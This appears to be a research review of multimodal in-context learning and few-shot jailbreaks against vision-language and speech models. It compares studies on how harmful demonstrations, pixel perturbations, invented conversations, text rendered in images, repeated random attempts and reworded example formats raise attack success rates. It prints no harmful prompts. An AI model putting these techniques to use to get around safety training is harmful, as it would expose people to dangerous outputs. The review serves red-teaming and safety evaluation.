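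Training on documents that interleave text and images helps models learn from demonstrations, perhaps because a few-shot prompt has a similar format. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting worked better when each demonstration ended with the same marker that closed each paragraph in the training documents. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a "cheat test", in which one of the demonstrations is the test question with its answer. Models trained on coherent sequences of video frames and explanations were better at finding the answer in the prompt than models trained on web pages.

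The models that dos Santos and colleagues compared also differed in design, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B on the model's original data plus about 23,600 synthetic few-shot prompts, in which only the pictures and their answers revealed the rule. Accuracy on TrueMICL, a set of tasks that require the demonstration pictures, rose from 18.9% to 39.7%. Adding the same number of ordinary conversations about several images instead raised it only to 21.5%. Training on multiple pictures therefore helped little unless the data was also structured as demonstrations.

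### What an image demonstration costs

A single image can now use as many tokens as dozens of short text demonstrations did in GPT-3's prompts. Anthropic allows up to 1,568 tokens per image on its standard models and 4,784 on its high-resolution ones. At those limits, 64 images use about 100,000 and 306,000 tokens respectively, before counting any text. A one-million-token window would hold about 640 images at the standard limit, or 209 at the higher one.

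Smaller images use far fewer tokens, but may lose fine detail. By Anthropic's formula, an image of 280 by 280 pixels takes 100 tokens, so 64 of them take 6,400. At the price in OpenAI's example, $4 per million tokens, 64 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels cost about 31 cents per request, so the expense adds up only over many requests. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* describes spreading this cost by putting up to 50 queries in one request after a shared set of demonstrations.

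### Do models look at the pictures?

Dos Santos and colleagues tested this by replacing the demonstration pictures with black ones and keeping the captions. Most of the seven models wrote captions about as good as before. Removing the pictures altogether improved some models' captions but made others' much worse, perhaps because the prompt no longer resembled those models' training data.

Dos Santos and colleagues also examined attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave almost no weight to the demonstration pictures and more to their captions. One version of InstructBLIP concentrated on the pictures and ignored the captions, but the captions it generated got worse with more demonstrations. The researchers conclude that these models learn from context mostly through text.

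Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, may weaken its ability to learn from demonstrations that contain images. The researchers compared Idefics2 before and after this training. The tuned version wrote much better captions without demonstrations, but with many demonstrations it scored about 20 points lower on CIDEr-D, a measure of similarity to captions written by people. Idefics2 was the only model they tested at both stages, so other models may not show the same effect.

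The captioning task also favoured text, because the researchers had chosen demonstrations with pictures similar to each target picture. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the demonstrations would include captions of other dogs on beaches, and a model could do well by reusing their words. The experiment shows that models can do without the demonstration pictures when the captions are this helpful, but it does not show that models are unable to use the pictures.

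In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) removed this advantage by presenting the same puzzles as either sentences or pictures. In each puzzle, the model had to name the odd one out in a group of coloured shapes. Only the demonstrations showed whether to judge by colour or shape.

| Model | Text, no demonstrations | Text, four demonstrations | Pictures, no demonstrations | Pictures, four demonstrations |
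|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

Demonstrations with pictures helped every model, but with four demonstrations each model still scored higher on text. The gap was smaller for the larger model in each family.

Models can score lower with pictures even when they can read them. Shabtay and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B two tasks of this kind. It scored 99.8% when the demonstrations were text, and about the same when it first described the pictures in words. Working directly from the pictures, it scored 78.3% with an instruction that hinted at the task and 44.8% with a generic one. The model could read the pictures and learn from examples, but had trouble doing both at once. Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.1% on TrueMICL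 with the generic instruction, so the weakness is not confined to small models.

Wang and Li looked for the cause in the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation. In the middle layers, the model linked each demonstration's label to the correct object in the picture, even when its final answer was wrong. But it used the demonstrations to produce its answer mainly in later layers, where those links had become unreliable. When they forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image tokens, the accuracy of Gemma-3 12B fell from 72.9% to 50.6%, close to its score without demonstrations. The same change reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3 27B to 0%, which suggests that the change damaged more than the model's use of demonstrations.

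Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, found that the relative importance of a demonstration's images and text depends on the task. In tests of two models, Li altered the questions and responses separately and concluded that the questions mattered more, because they specify the task.

### When correct examples make a model worse

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters and found that adding demonstrations can make performance worse. The models sorted pictures into four classes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one condition, the demonstrations used the classes' real names. In another, they used arbitrary words, whose meanings a model could learn only from the prompt.

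The table shows results for photographs of everyday objects and animals, first without demonstrations and then with them. The two Qwen2-VL models received 16 demonstrations, and the others received eight.

| Model | Real names | Arbitrary words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 84% → 24% | 28% → 16% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
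| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

Rostami distinguishes a model's ability to stay accurate when given demonstrations from its ability to learn from them. SmolVLM-2B kept most of its accuracy but learned almost nothing new, while the two 7B models learned the arbitrary words and mostly kept their accuracy on the real names.

Prompt length does not explain the worst declines. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 94% to 43% after one demonstration, and then only to 38% after 64. With one demonstration, 83% of its answers repeated that demonstration's label. It still gave a valid class name every time, but it was copying the label instead of classifying the image. Some of the weakest models instead produced more malformed answers as the prompt grew.

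The decline was milder on open-ended questions about photographs, which have no short list of labels to copy. Qwen2-VL-2B's score on VQAv2 fell from 70% to 62% with 16 demonstrations. Its score on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test of school science, rose from 18% to 29%, probably because the examples showed it how to format an answer.

Rostami also tested four commercial models. Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained their accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations before partly recovering. This result comes from a single run on at most 40 pictures. Sonnet 4.5 also learned the arbitrary words and made no errors on drawings of simple shapes, so it could use demonstrations. Its below-chance score might partly reflect the form of its answers, since these commercial models tended to reply at length.

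### When examples make a model look again

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a Princeton University study by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), found large benefits from demonstrations. The study used pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs the peacock in the picture has, a model often answers "two", the number real peacocks have.

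The main test had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 edited ones, and covered counting, colour, shape, direction and position. The researchers used up to 32 demonstrations, with each answer appearing equally often where possible, and repeated each test with ten different sets of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught it the answer format, its scores on both groups should have improved by similar amounts. Models with roughly 30 billion parameters from five families gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points overall.

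Qwen3-VL 32B relied on the pictures in the demonstrations when counting. It scored 32% without demonstrations and 54% with 16, but 28% when Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstration pictures with blank ones. They also traced which parts of the target picture the model used, and found that demonstrations shifted its attention from parts that identified the animal to the legs. Without demonstrations, blocking the identifying parts raised accuracy from 32% to 46%, while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28%.

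Demonstrations did not give the models abilities they lacked. When the researchers asked the models to count eight to 16 plain shapes, demonstrations helped with some numbers and hurt with others. This matches Min and colleagues' view that demonstrations mostly bring out what a model can already do.

### Reconciling the two results

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model tested in both studies, got worse when given demonstrations. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 64% in Rostami's test with photographs, and from 88% to 27% at counting plain circles with 16 demonstrations in the Princeton study. Qwen3.5 4B did even worse on the circles, dropping from 95% to 23%. Most of the gains in the Princeton study came from models with at least 27 billion parameters, while Rostami tested no open model above 11 billion.

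Tests with shuffled labels support the same conclusion. On a set of simple pictures, 32 demonstrations with shuffled labels lowered Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy from 81% to 58%, because the model was learning from the wrong answers. The 2B version stayed at about 64%, so it was barely using the labels' meaning. Rostami likewise found that shuffling made little difference to Qwen2-VL-2B. Rostami argues that training methods matter more than size, and the 11B Llama's collapse shows that a larger model isn't always more robust. But in both Qwen families Rostami tested, the larger model held up better, and the experiment did not vary training methods separately.

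The tasks also differed. Rostami mostly gave models tasks they already did well, which left little room for improvement. The Princeton researchers chose edited pictures to bring out errors that models could correct by using the image better. Their pictures were also larger, at 512 by 512 pixels compared with Rostami's 112 by 112. Neither difference explains Sonnet 4.5's result, and the Princeton researchers tested no closed models.

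### What to expect from harmful demonstrations

Much of the effect of a few-shot jailbreak should come from the text of the demonstrated responses, because the text alone can show that an assistant agreed to a request. If so, replacing the demonstration images with blank ones should barely change the attack success rate. The images should matter more when the request appears only in them, because the text then doesn't show what the assistant agreed to.

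Returns should diminish after the first several demonstrations. When Qwen2-VL-7B learned arbitrary names for photographs, going from two demonstrations to four added 26 points, from four to eight added 15, and from eight to 16 added 8. The best number will differ between models, since the larger Qwen3-VL models still improved from 16 to 32 demonstrations, while InternVL3.5 and Qwen3.5 got worse after about eight to 16. Results will also depend on which examples are used. Qwen3-VL 32B's counting accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points across sets of 16 demonstrations, so a test with one set could be badly misleading.

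Using a very large number of image demonstrations should be expensive and may weaken the attack. The model might give fewer harmful answers only because its answers are less coherent, and testers could mistake the low attack success rate for good safety training. They can check for this by asking harmless questions after the same demonstrations and seeing whether the model still answers correctly.

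## How well do harmful demonstrations work on multimodal models?

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested few-shot jailbreaks on seven vision-language models. In their main image test, twelve harmful demonstrations raised the attack success rate by 35 to 41 percentage points on every model, and took GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash above 50%. The researchers also added adversarial perturbations to the inputs, so demonstrations alone might have a smaller effect. A test with spoken demonstrations used no perturbations, but its results varied greatly between models.

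### From zero to twelve demonstrations

The seven models were four sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 2 to 30 billion parameters, plus Kimi-VL, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues attacked each in three ways, named after the part of the input they perturbed. Image attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, text attacks could shift the words' embeddings by up to 10% of their length, and mixed attacks did both. The demonstrated answers were text in all three. The researchers perturbed the target query in the same way as the demonstrations, ran each test five times and averaged the results.

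The table shows attack success rates for the image attack on three of the models.

| Harmful demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 19.7% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 44.5% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| 12 | 52.2% | 55.5% | 65.0% |

The success rate rose with every increase in the number of demonstrations, for all seven models and all three attacks. Larger Qwen models were harder to attack at every number of demonstrations. The success rate rose from 38% to 73% on the smallest and from 23% to 63% on the largest, a slightly larger gain.

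### Pictures or text?

On Qwen3-VL-8B, eight demonstrations added about 31 points to both the image attack and the text attack. The image attack led by nearly five points both with no demonstrations and with eight, so for this model the gap comes from the target query rather than the demonstrations. One would expect demonstrations to work equally well in both forms if a model learns mainly from the text of the demonstrated answers.

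On Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, the two rates were almost equal without demonstrations, but the image attack led by seven points with eight. Averaged over the seven models, the image attack led by 2.5 points with no demonstrations, 4.9 with eight and 3.8 with twelve.

Even these small gaps depend on how strongly the researchers perturbed each kind of input. A change of 16 steps per pixel and a 10% shift in an embedding have no common unit. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the text perturbation to 20%, the text attack on Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.3%, higher than the standard image attack. The results therefore can't show that harmful demonstrations are more dangerous with pictures than without.

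The mixed attack usually had the highest success rate, but it also had most of its advantage from the start. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it started nine points above the image attack, and its lead shrank to less than one point with eight demonstrations. The experiments don't include a more direct test, which would replace the demonstration pictures with blank ones and keep the answers, as researchers have done with harmless tasks.

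### Share, variety and delivery

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful demonstrations while keeping the total at eight. The rest were benign, meaning they showed the model behaving safely. The rates below are again for the image attack.

| Harmful demonstrations out of eight | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.6% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 35.1% | 40.8% |
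| 6 | 36.2% | 39.6% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 44.5% | 47.1% | 57.7% |

With two harmful demonstrations and six benign ones, all three models were about as safe as with no demonstrations, so each benign demonstration cancelled about a third of a harmful one. At that rate, four of each should have two-thirds of the effect of four harmful ones alone. On Qwen3-VL-8B they did, measured on the log-odds scale. On GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the four benign demonstrations cancelled less than a third of the harmful ones' effect.

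Drawing demonstrations from more categories of harm also made the attack more effective. The image attack succeeded on 31.0% of requests to GPT-5.4 when all eight harmful demonstrations came from a single category, such as fraud, and on 36.8%, 44.5% and 46.1% when they came from two, four and eight categories. Eight demonstrations from one category did slightly worse than four from several categories in the standard test.

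This could mean that varied examples suggest a broader pattern, as in the rhymes about eggs, bees and the sky. A simpler possibility is that varied demonstrations are more likely to include one on the query's subject. The requests cover 13 categories, so demonstrations from one category match the subject of roughly one target query in 13, while demonstrations from eight categories match more than half. Anil and colleagues had found on Claude 2.0 that demonstrations usually work better when some of them match the query's subject. Separating the two effects would require success rates for matching and non-matching queries, but the published results combine them.

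Zhang and colleagues also tested spreading the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation instead of putting them all in one. Success still rose with the number of demonstrations, so they conclude that only the accumulated evidence matters, not its placement. However, with eight demonstrations, the multi-turn version was weaker in all 21 combinations of model and attack, by 1 to 9 percentage points. The image attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 42.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 47.1% to 40.7% on Gemini. This suggests that an attacker gains little from being able to write separate assistant turns.

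### Does every demonstration count equally?

In the simplest Bayesian account, each harmful demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds of a hidden harmful mode. Converting the success rates to log-odds gives a first check of this. For Qwen3-VL-8B without demonstrations, the success rate of 0.263 becomes ln(0.263/0.737), or −1.03. The table shows how much each group of four demonstrations added to the log-odds in the image attack.

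| Model | First four | Next four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The first four demonstrations added about 1.0 to the log-odds of a successful attack, and each later group of four mostly added about 0.3. The smaller later gains don't necessarily contradict the theory that each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, because the theory concerns the log-odds that the model is in its harmful mode, not the log-odds of success. If the model sometimes refuses even in that mode, the success rate levels off below 100%, and equal increases in the log-odds of the harmful mode produce shrinking increases in the log-odds of success.

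Suppose the harmful mode answers 70% of the time, the safe mode never does, the log-odds of the harmful mode start at −0.5, and each demonstration adds 0.3. The predicted success rates for 0, 4, 8 and 12 demonstrations are 26%, 47%, 61% and 67%. The measured rates for Qwen3-VL-8B were 26%, 49%, 58% and 65%. The data are therefore roughly compatible with each demonstration adding the same amount of evidence, up to a ceiling on the success rate. The ceiling can't be much lower than 70%, since the same model reached 69.8% with eight demonstrations under a stronger perturbation.

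The fitted log-odds of −0.5 imply that the harmful mode has a probability of 38% before the model sees any demonstrations, even though safety training is supposed to make that mode rare. The perturbed target query may partly explain why the probability is so high.

A formula in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations fits better and needs no ceiling. Bigelow and colleagues proposed one like it for text models. If the total evidence is 0.5 times the square root of the number of demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-8B should reach 49%, 60% and 67% with four, eight and twelve demonstrations. For GPT-5.4, which has a lower baseline, the same formula predicts 34%, 44% and 51%, close to the measured 34%, 44% and 52%. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of variety with a penalty for similar pairs, but this fits badly. If the penalty accounts for the slowdown on Qwen3-VL-8B between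 four and eight demonstrations, the total evidence should shrink from 1.3 to 1.0 between eight and twelve, but it grew to 1.6.

Some results don't fit any of these smooth curves. On the largest Qwen model, successive groups of four demonstrations added 23, 6 and 12 points to the image attack. In 10 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, the last four demonstrations added more than the middle four. If each demonstration added the same amount of evidence, gains could grow and then shrink, but they could not shrink and then grow again. Chance or differences between the demonstrations could explain some of these cases.

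Zhang and colleagues also tested their theory by fitting a formula to some of their results and using it to predict the rest. In the formula, the log-odds of success have no ceiling and are a weighted sum of the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the total, the strength of the perturbation and the number of categories. On the held-out results, the predictions were off by 3.1 points on average. The formula is useful for estimating the success rate of a similar attack, but its accuracy is weak evidence for hidden modes, because any formula that rises smoothly with the same four quantities might do as well. The researchers report no comparison with such a formula.

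The most robust pattern in the data is that the total effect of the demonstrations was similar across models. Over twelve demonstrations, the log-odds of success for the image attack rose by 1.5 to 1.8 on all seven models, a four- to sixfold increase in the odds, although their starting success rates ranged from 16% to 38%. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar in text models, where training changed the starting point much more than the effect of further demonstrations.

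### What the perturbations add

An altered picture can jailbreak a model without any demonstrations. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) adjusted the pixels in a photograph of a panda until the open model MiniGPT-4 became more likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences. They then showed the model this picture together with other harmful requests. MiniGPT-4 refused one request for help with a violent crime 70% of the time when shown the original panda, but complied 78% of the time when shown the altered one, although none of the 66 sentences concerned that request.

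Qi and colleagues call the 66 sentences a "few-shot" corpus, which could be confused with few-shot jailbreaks. They use the sentences to optimise the picture beforehand and don't include them in the prompt, so the model has no demonstrations to continue. *I am bad* (2025) describes the same approach for sound, optimising a recording on a "few-shot" corpus.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods. By default, they limited changes to 16 steps per pixel, as Qi and colleagues did for the panda. Their tests without demonstrations already included a perturbed target query, so the 15.8% compliance rate for GPT-5.4 in those tests is not its normal rate. Adding twelve demonstrations, also perturbed, raised the rate to 52.2%. The increase could come from the compliant answers, the extra perturbed pictures, or both.

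The strength of the perturbation clearly matters. The rates below are for eight demonstrations in the image attack.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.9% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 44.5% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| 32 | 49.2% | 53.8% | 66.1% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 58.1% | 69.8% |

Quadrupling the standard perturbation helped the attack on all three models more than four further demonstrations did. The missing row is the one for zero. The weakest setting is 8, and the appendix contains no test with clean demonstrations and a clean target query. (One appendix table does have a column for zero, but it refers to a separate perturbation meant to fool a defence, and the underlying attack is still perturbed.)

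The compliant answers probably account for a good part of the effect. With eight demonstrations at the weakest setting, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded two and a half times as often as without demonstrations, even though the test without demonstrations used the stronger perturbation. Benign demonstrations also lowered the success rate, so the content of the answers matters, not just the number of pictures. But these tables don't give the success rate of plain demonstrations.

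The text attack perturbs embeddings, but outside users can give GPT-5.4 and Gemini only words and images. The researchers must have turned the perturbed embeddings back into words at some point, though they don't describe this step.

### Mild requests and a single judge

The main test set mixes mild requests, such as those for financial advice, with serious ones, and success rates can differ widely between categories. *Visual Contextual Attack* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives results by category for a test set with nearly the same 13 categories. A simple attack on GPT-4o, which only paired each request with a related picture, succeeded on 2% of the requests about illegal activity, 47% of those for financial advice and 65% of those about political lobbying. A model that answered everything in two of 13 equal categories and refused everything else would answer 15% of the requests, almost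 exactly GPT-5.4's rate without demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues don't give rates by category, but they repeated the attack on Qwen3-VL-8B with two other sets of requests. With eight demonstrations, the image attack succeeded on 57.1% of AdvBench and 59.2% of JailbreakBench, close to the 57.7% on the main set. Requests for advice therefore don't explain the attack's high success rate on this model. They report no such check for GPT-5.4 or Gemini, or for any model without demonstrations.

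GPT-5 was the only judge, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged more answers with demonstrations than without them, the real trend is weaker than the reported one.

The reported standard deviations are also suspect. For all seven models, those for the image attack with no demonstrations are identical, to two decimal places, to those for the prompts with two harmful and six benign demonstrations. Those for the test with twelve demonstrations match those for the test with the strongest perturbation in the same way. The averages differ in both cases. Separate experiments would almost never produce such matches, so some of the standard deviations were probably copied from one table to another by mistake. The averages may still be right, but readers can't rely on the reported standard deviations to judge whether a difference of two or three points is real.

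### Invented conversations about a picture

Miao and colleagues also invent replies for the assistant, but in a different way. Their attack, VisCo, gives the model a picture and three rounds of invented conversation about it, such as an argument in which the assistant has already begun to discuss the harmful subject. The real request comes next in that conversation. Another model writes the conversation and rewords the request so that it looks less harmful.

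VisCo's invented turns all lead up to one request about one picture, whereas an attacker can reuse separate demonstrations for other queries. A few-shot jailbreak is like a prompt containing three unrelated rhyming answers, while VisCo is like a prompt in which the user and the assistant have already agreed to write a poem about tulips and finished the first verse.

In their main test, Miao and colleagues report an 85% success rate on GPT-4o and similar or higher rates on three other models. They counted a request as successful if any of five attempts worked. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, they made one attempt at each of 50 requests and removed or changed one part of the attack at a time.

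| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete, with three invented rounds | 50% |
| No invented conversation | 36% |
| Two invented rounds | 42% |
| Four invented rounds | 54% |
| Three rounds, final request not reworded | 42% |

The invented conversation added 14 percentage points to the success rate, or seven requests out of 50, and some of that difference could be luck. The reworded request alone succeeded more than a third of the time. So the conversation seems to help, and longer ones seem to help more, but most of the attack's success doesn't depend on it.

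On the same 50 requests, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 50% to 76%. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. Some requests must therefore be much harder than others, and repeating the attack helps little with those.

### Pictures that carry the request

Other attacks on vision-language models put the harmful request itself into an image. In FigStep, the best-known example, the image shows written text, and the accompanying message asks the model to act on it. Such typographic attacks contain no examples of compliance. They work if safety training has taught a model to refuse requests in text but not the same requests in an image.

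FigStep, which uses typographic pictures, succeeds much more often on some models than on others. Miao and colleagues measured success rates of 12% on GPT-4o and 64% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Zhang and colleagues measured 15% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.5% on the largest Qwen3-VL model, far below the rates for their own attack with eight demonstrations. A model that resists typographic pictures can evidently still be vulnerable to perturbed demonstrations.

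More elaborate versions succeed more often. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, hid requests in a code made of visual symbols and succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DMN*, spread a request over several pictures, added an unrelated puzzle as a distraction, and succeeded over 90% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. These pictures hold pieces of one request rather than separate examples, although a prompt with several pictures can resemble a few-shot prompt.

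### Many attempts, with and without demonstrations

Models can be harder to jailbreak through images than through text. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that repeatedly makes small random changes to a request until one version succeeds. The changes include random capital letters in text; the font, colour and position of requests written in images; and the speed, pitch and background noise of speech. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, GPT-4o answered 87% of 159 harmful requests in text but 56% in images. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 48% in text, 25% in images and 59% in speech.

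The order of the three therefore depends on the model and the attack. Random capitals and random fonts are not comparable, and neither are the two kinds of perturbation in the 2026 experiments, so part of each gap may come from how much the changes disrupt the model's reading of the request.

Hughes and colleagues also combined many-shot prompting with their method of making random changes to the prompt, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text only. A single attempt with 100 harmful demonstrations succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. Random changes without demonstrations took 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate. Adding the demonstrations and randomly shuffling their order reduced this to 274 attempts.

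An attack that seems almost ineffective in a single attempt can therefore save an attacker thousands of attempts. The same effect may be present in other studies that reported low single-attempt success rates. For images and speech, the researchers placed other kinds of text before the request, so they didn't test whether demonstrations with pictures would have the same effect.

### Spoken demonstrations

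The clearest test of plain demonstrations outside text comes from audio. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted the In-Context Attack of Wei and colleagues to synthetic speech, without any perturbation. They tried one, two and three harmful examples before each of 246 requests, on 12 models that accept speech. GPT-4o rated the responses, and its ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of human reviewers on a sample of 180.

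| Model | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0% | 94.3% | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 1.2% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 21.5% | 30.9% | 18.9% | 10.6% |

One spoken example raised the average success rate by about nine points, but further examples lowered it, the opposite of what happens with text and pictures. Although one example raised the average, it lowered the rate on seven models and raised it on five. GPT-4o-Audio and Qwen2-Audio refused almost everything.

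Peng and colleagues attribute the decline to prompt length. A prompt with three examples lasts five and a half minutes on average, longer than many of these models can process. A model that has lost track of the recording can't give a harmful answer, so a low rate in the last column may mean that the model failed to follow the prompt, not that it refused. Length is a less convincing explanation for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can handle much longer recordings but whose rate still rose from 1.2% to 65.9% and then fell to 0.4%. All the prompts drew on the same three examples, so the result may depend heavily on which ones were included and in what order. Averaging over several sets of examples, as Wei and colleagues did with text, would show whether the pattern is real.

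The same 12 models also received the attack in writing. Here a request counted as answered if any of the three prompts succeeded, which favours the attack. Even so, written examples made nine of the 12 models safer than they were with no examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered none of the requests in writing and 66.3% in speech, while Freeze-Omni answered none in writing and 98.4% in speech. Two older models answered more requests in writing than in speech, perhaps because they understood speech poorly. For models that understand both, the most likely explanation for the gap is that safety training included written attacks of this kind and did not carry over fully to spoken ones.

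Three examples are few, even for audio. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a study of harmless audio tasks, used up to eight, which it describes as enough to show where the effect of adding more levels off. Jailbreak tests with eight examples would need models that can follow a 15-minute recording.

Research on video has so far concentrated on weaknesses other than harmful demonstrations. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) presents a test set of 2,920 videos, each made from several clips, and reports that attacks succeed more often when the scenes are dynamic and varied. *SceneJail* (2026) reports that a model may refuse a harmful request after one video and answer it after another. In both cases, as in a few-shot jailbreak, the context of a request affects whether the model refuses, but the clips contain no examples of an assistant complying.

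## Why are some current models still vulnerable to so simple a method?

Two studies from 2026 report different results for GPT-5.4, though differences between their tests can account for most of the gap. In April, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), of the security company Adversa AI, reported in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that harmful demonstrations in plain question-and-answer form never got the model to answer a harmful request. In September, Zhang and colleagues reported that eight text demonstrations succeeded 36% of the time on the same model. The original attack now seems to fail on the best-defended models when a request is clearly harmful, but altered versions still work on some of them.

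### Two results for GPT-5.4

| | Polyakov and Kuznetsov | Zhang and colleagues, text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Five, all clearly harmful | 13 categories, some of them mild |
| Demonstrations | Three harmful, three harmless | Eight harmful |
| Wording | Plain | Perturbed |
| Judge | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 |
| Success without demonstrations | 0% | 10.8% |
| Success with demonstrations | 0% | 35.7% |

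The most important difference is probably in the requests. Polyakov and Kuznetsov made five requests, for things such as malware and an incendiary weapon, ten times each, and GPT-5.4 refused every time even without demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues' set includes milder requests, and the model answered about one in nine without demonstrations.

The success rate of a few-shot attack depends partly on how often the model would answer without demonstrations. In the mix closest to Adversa's, four harmful and four benign demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues' text attack succeeded 28.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% without demonstrations. That multiplies the odds of success by about 3.3. If the true rate on Adversa's requests is 1% without demonstrations, the same multiplier would raise it to about 3%, and 50 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in five. If the rate without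 demonstrations is 0.1%, all 50 would fail 85% of the time. Demonstrations could therefore have had the same effect on the odds in both studies, with Adversa's test too small to detect it.

The effect of the perturbations is harder to assess because Zhang and colleagues report no test with unaltered text. Halving the text perturbation lowered the success rate on GPT-5.4 only from 35.7% to 34.6%, while doubling it raised the rate to 46.5%. This suggests that a weak perturbation adds little, but even a slight change might help if it gives the prompt odd wording that safety training did not cover.

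The two judges also applied different standards. Zhang and colleagues counted any response that broke the rule for its category, so a personal investment recommendation could count as a success. Adversa's judge scored responses from 0 to 4 and counted only those that scored at least 2 and contained harmful content. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain Zhang and colleagues' 35.7%, because their judge recorded only 10.8% without demonstrations.

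Adversa's result is also narrower than "never" implies. Polyakov and Kuznetsov put the whole prompt in one user message, so they did not test an attacker who writes separate assistant turns through an API. Real role markers had made a large difference on a small Llama model, but Zhang and colleagues found that spreading the demonstrations over several turns slightly weakened the attack on GPT-5.4. Running Adversa's five requests with eight harmful demonstrations, once in plain wording and once perturbed, would show how much each difference contributes.

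### The same examples in an unfamiliar form

Polyakov and Kuznetsov then rewrote the failed harmful examples as plain questions and answers, keeping the content but giving it an unfamiliar, abstract form. The success rate on the five requests rose from 0% to 58%. The rewritten prompt never worked without harmful examples, so the form was not enough by itself. It succeeded 28% of the time with one example and 94% with five. Making the model's output more or less random had no clear effect, so the successes were not just luck.

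Adding harmless examples to this version of the attack raised its success rate from 14% to as high as 94%, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiments harmless examples weakened the attack. The simple Bayesian account, in which each harmless example is evidence for a safe mode, does not predict this increase. Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest that in their format the harmless examples help define the task by contrast.

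The highest success rates come from the same five requests that the researchers used to develop the attack. They also tested the finished version on 20 requests from HarmBench, ten times each, and it succeeded in 48 of 200 attempts (24%). The model refused all 20 when asked directly. The attack never worked on eight of the requests and worked all ten times on one. That one closely resembles a demonstration in the published prompt, so the model may have expanded an answer it had just been given. Without that request, the success rate is 20%.

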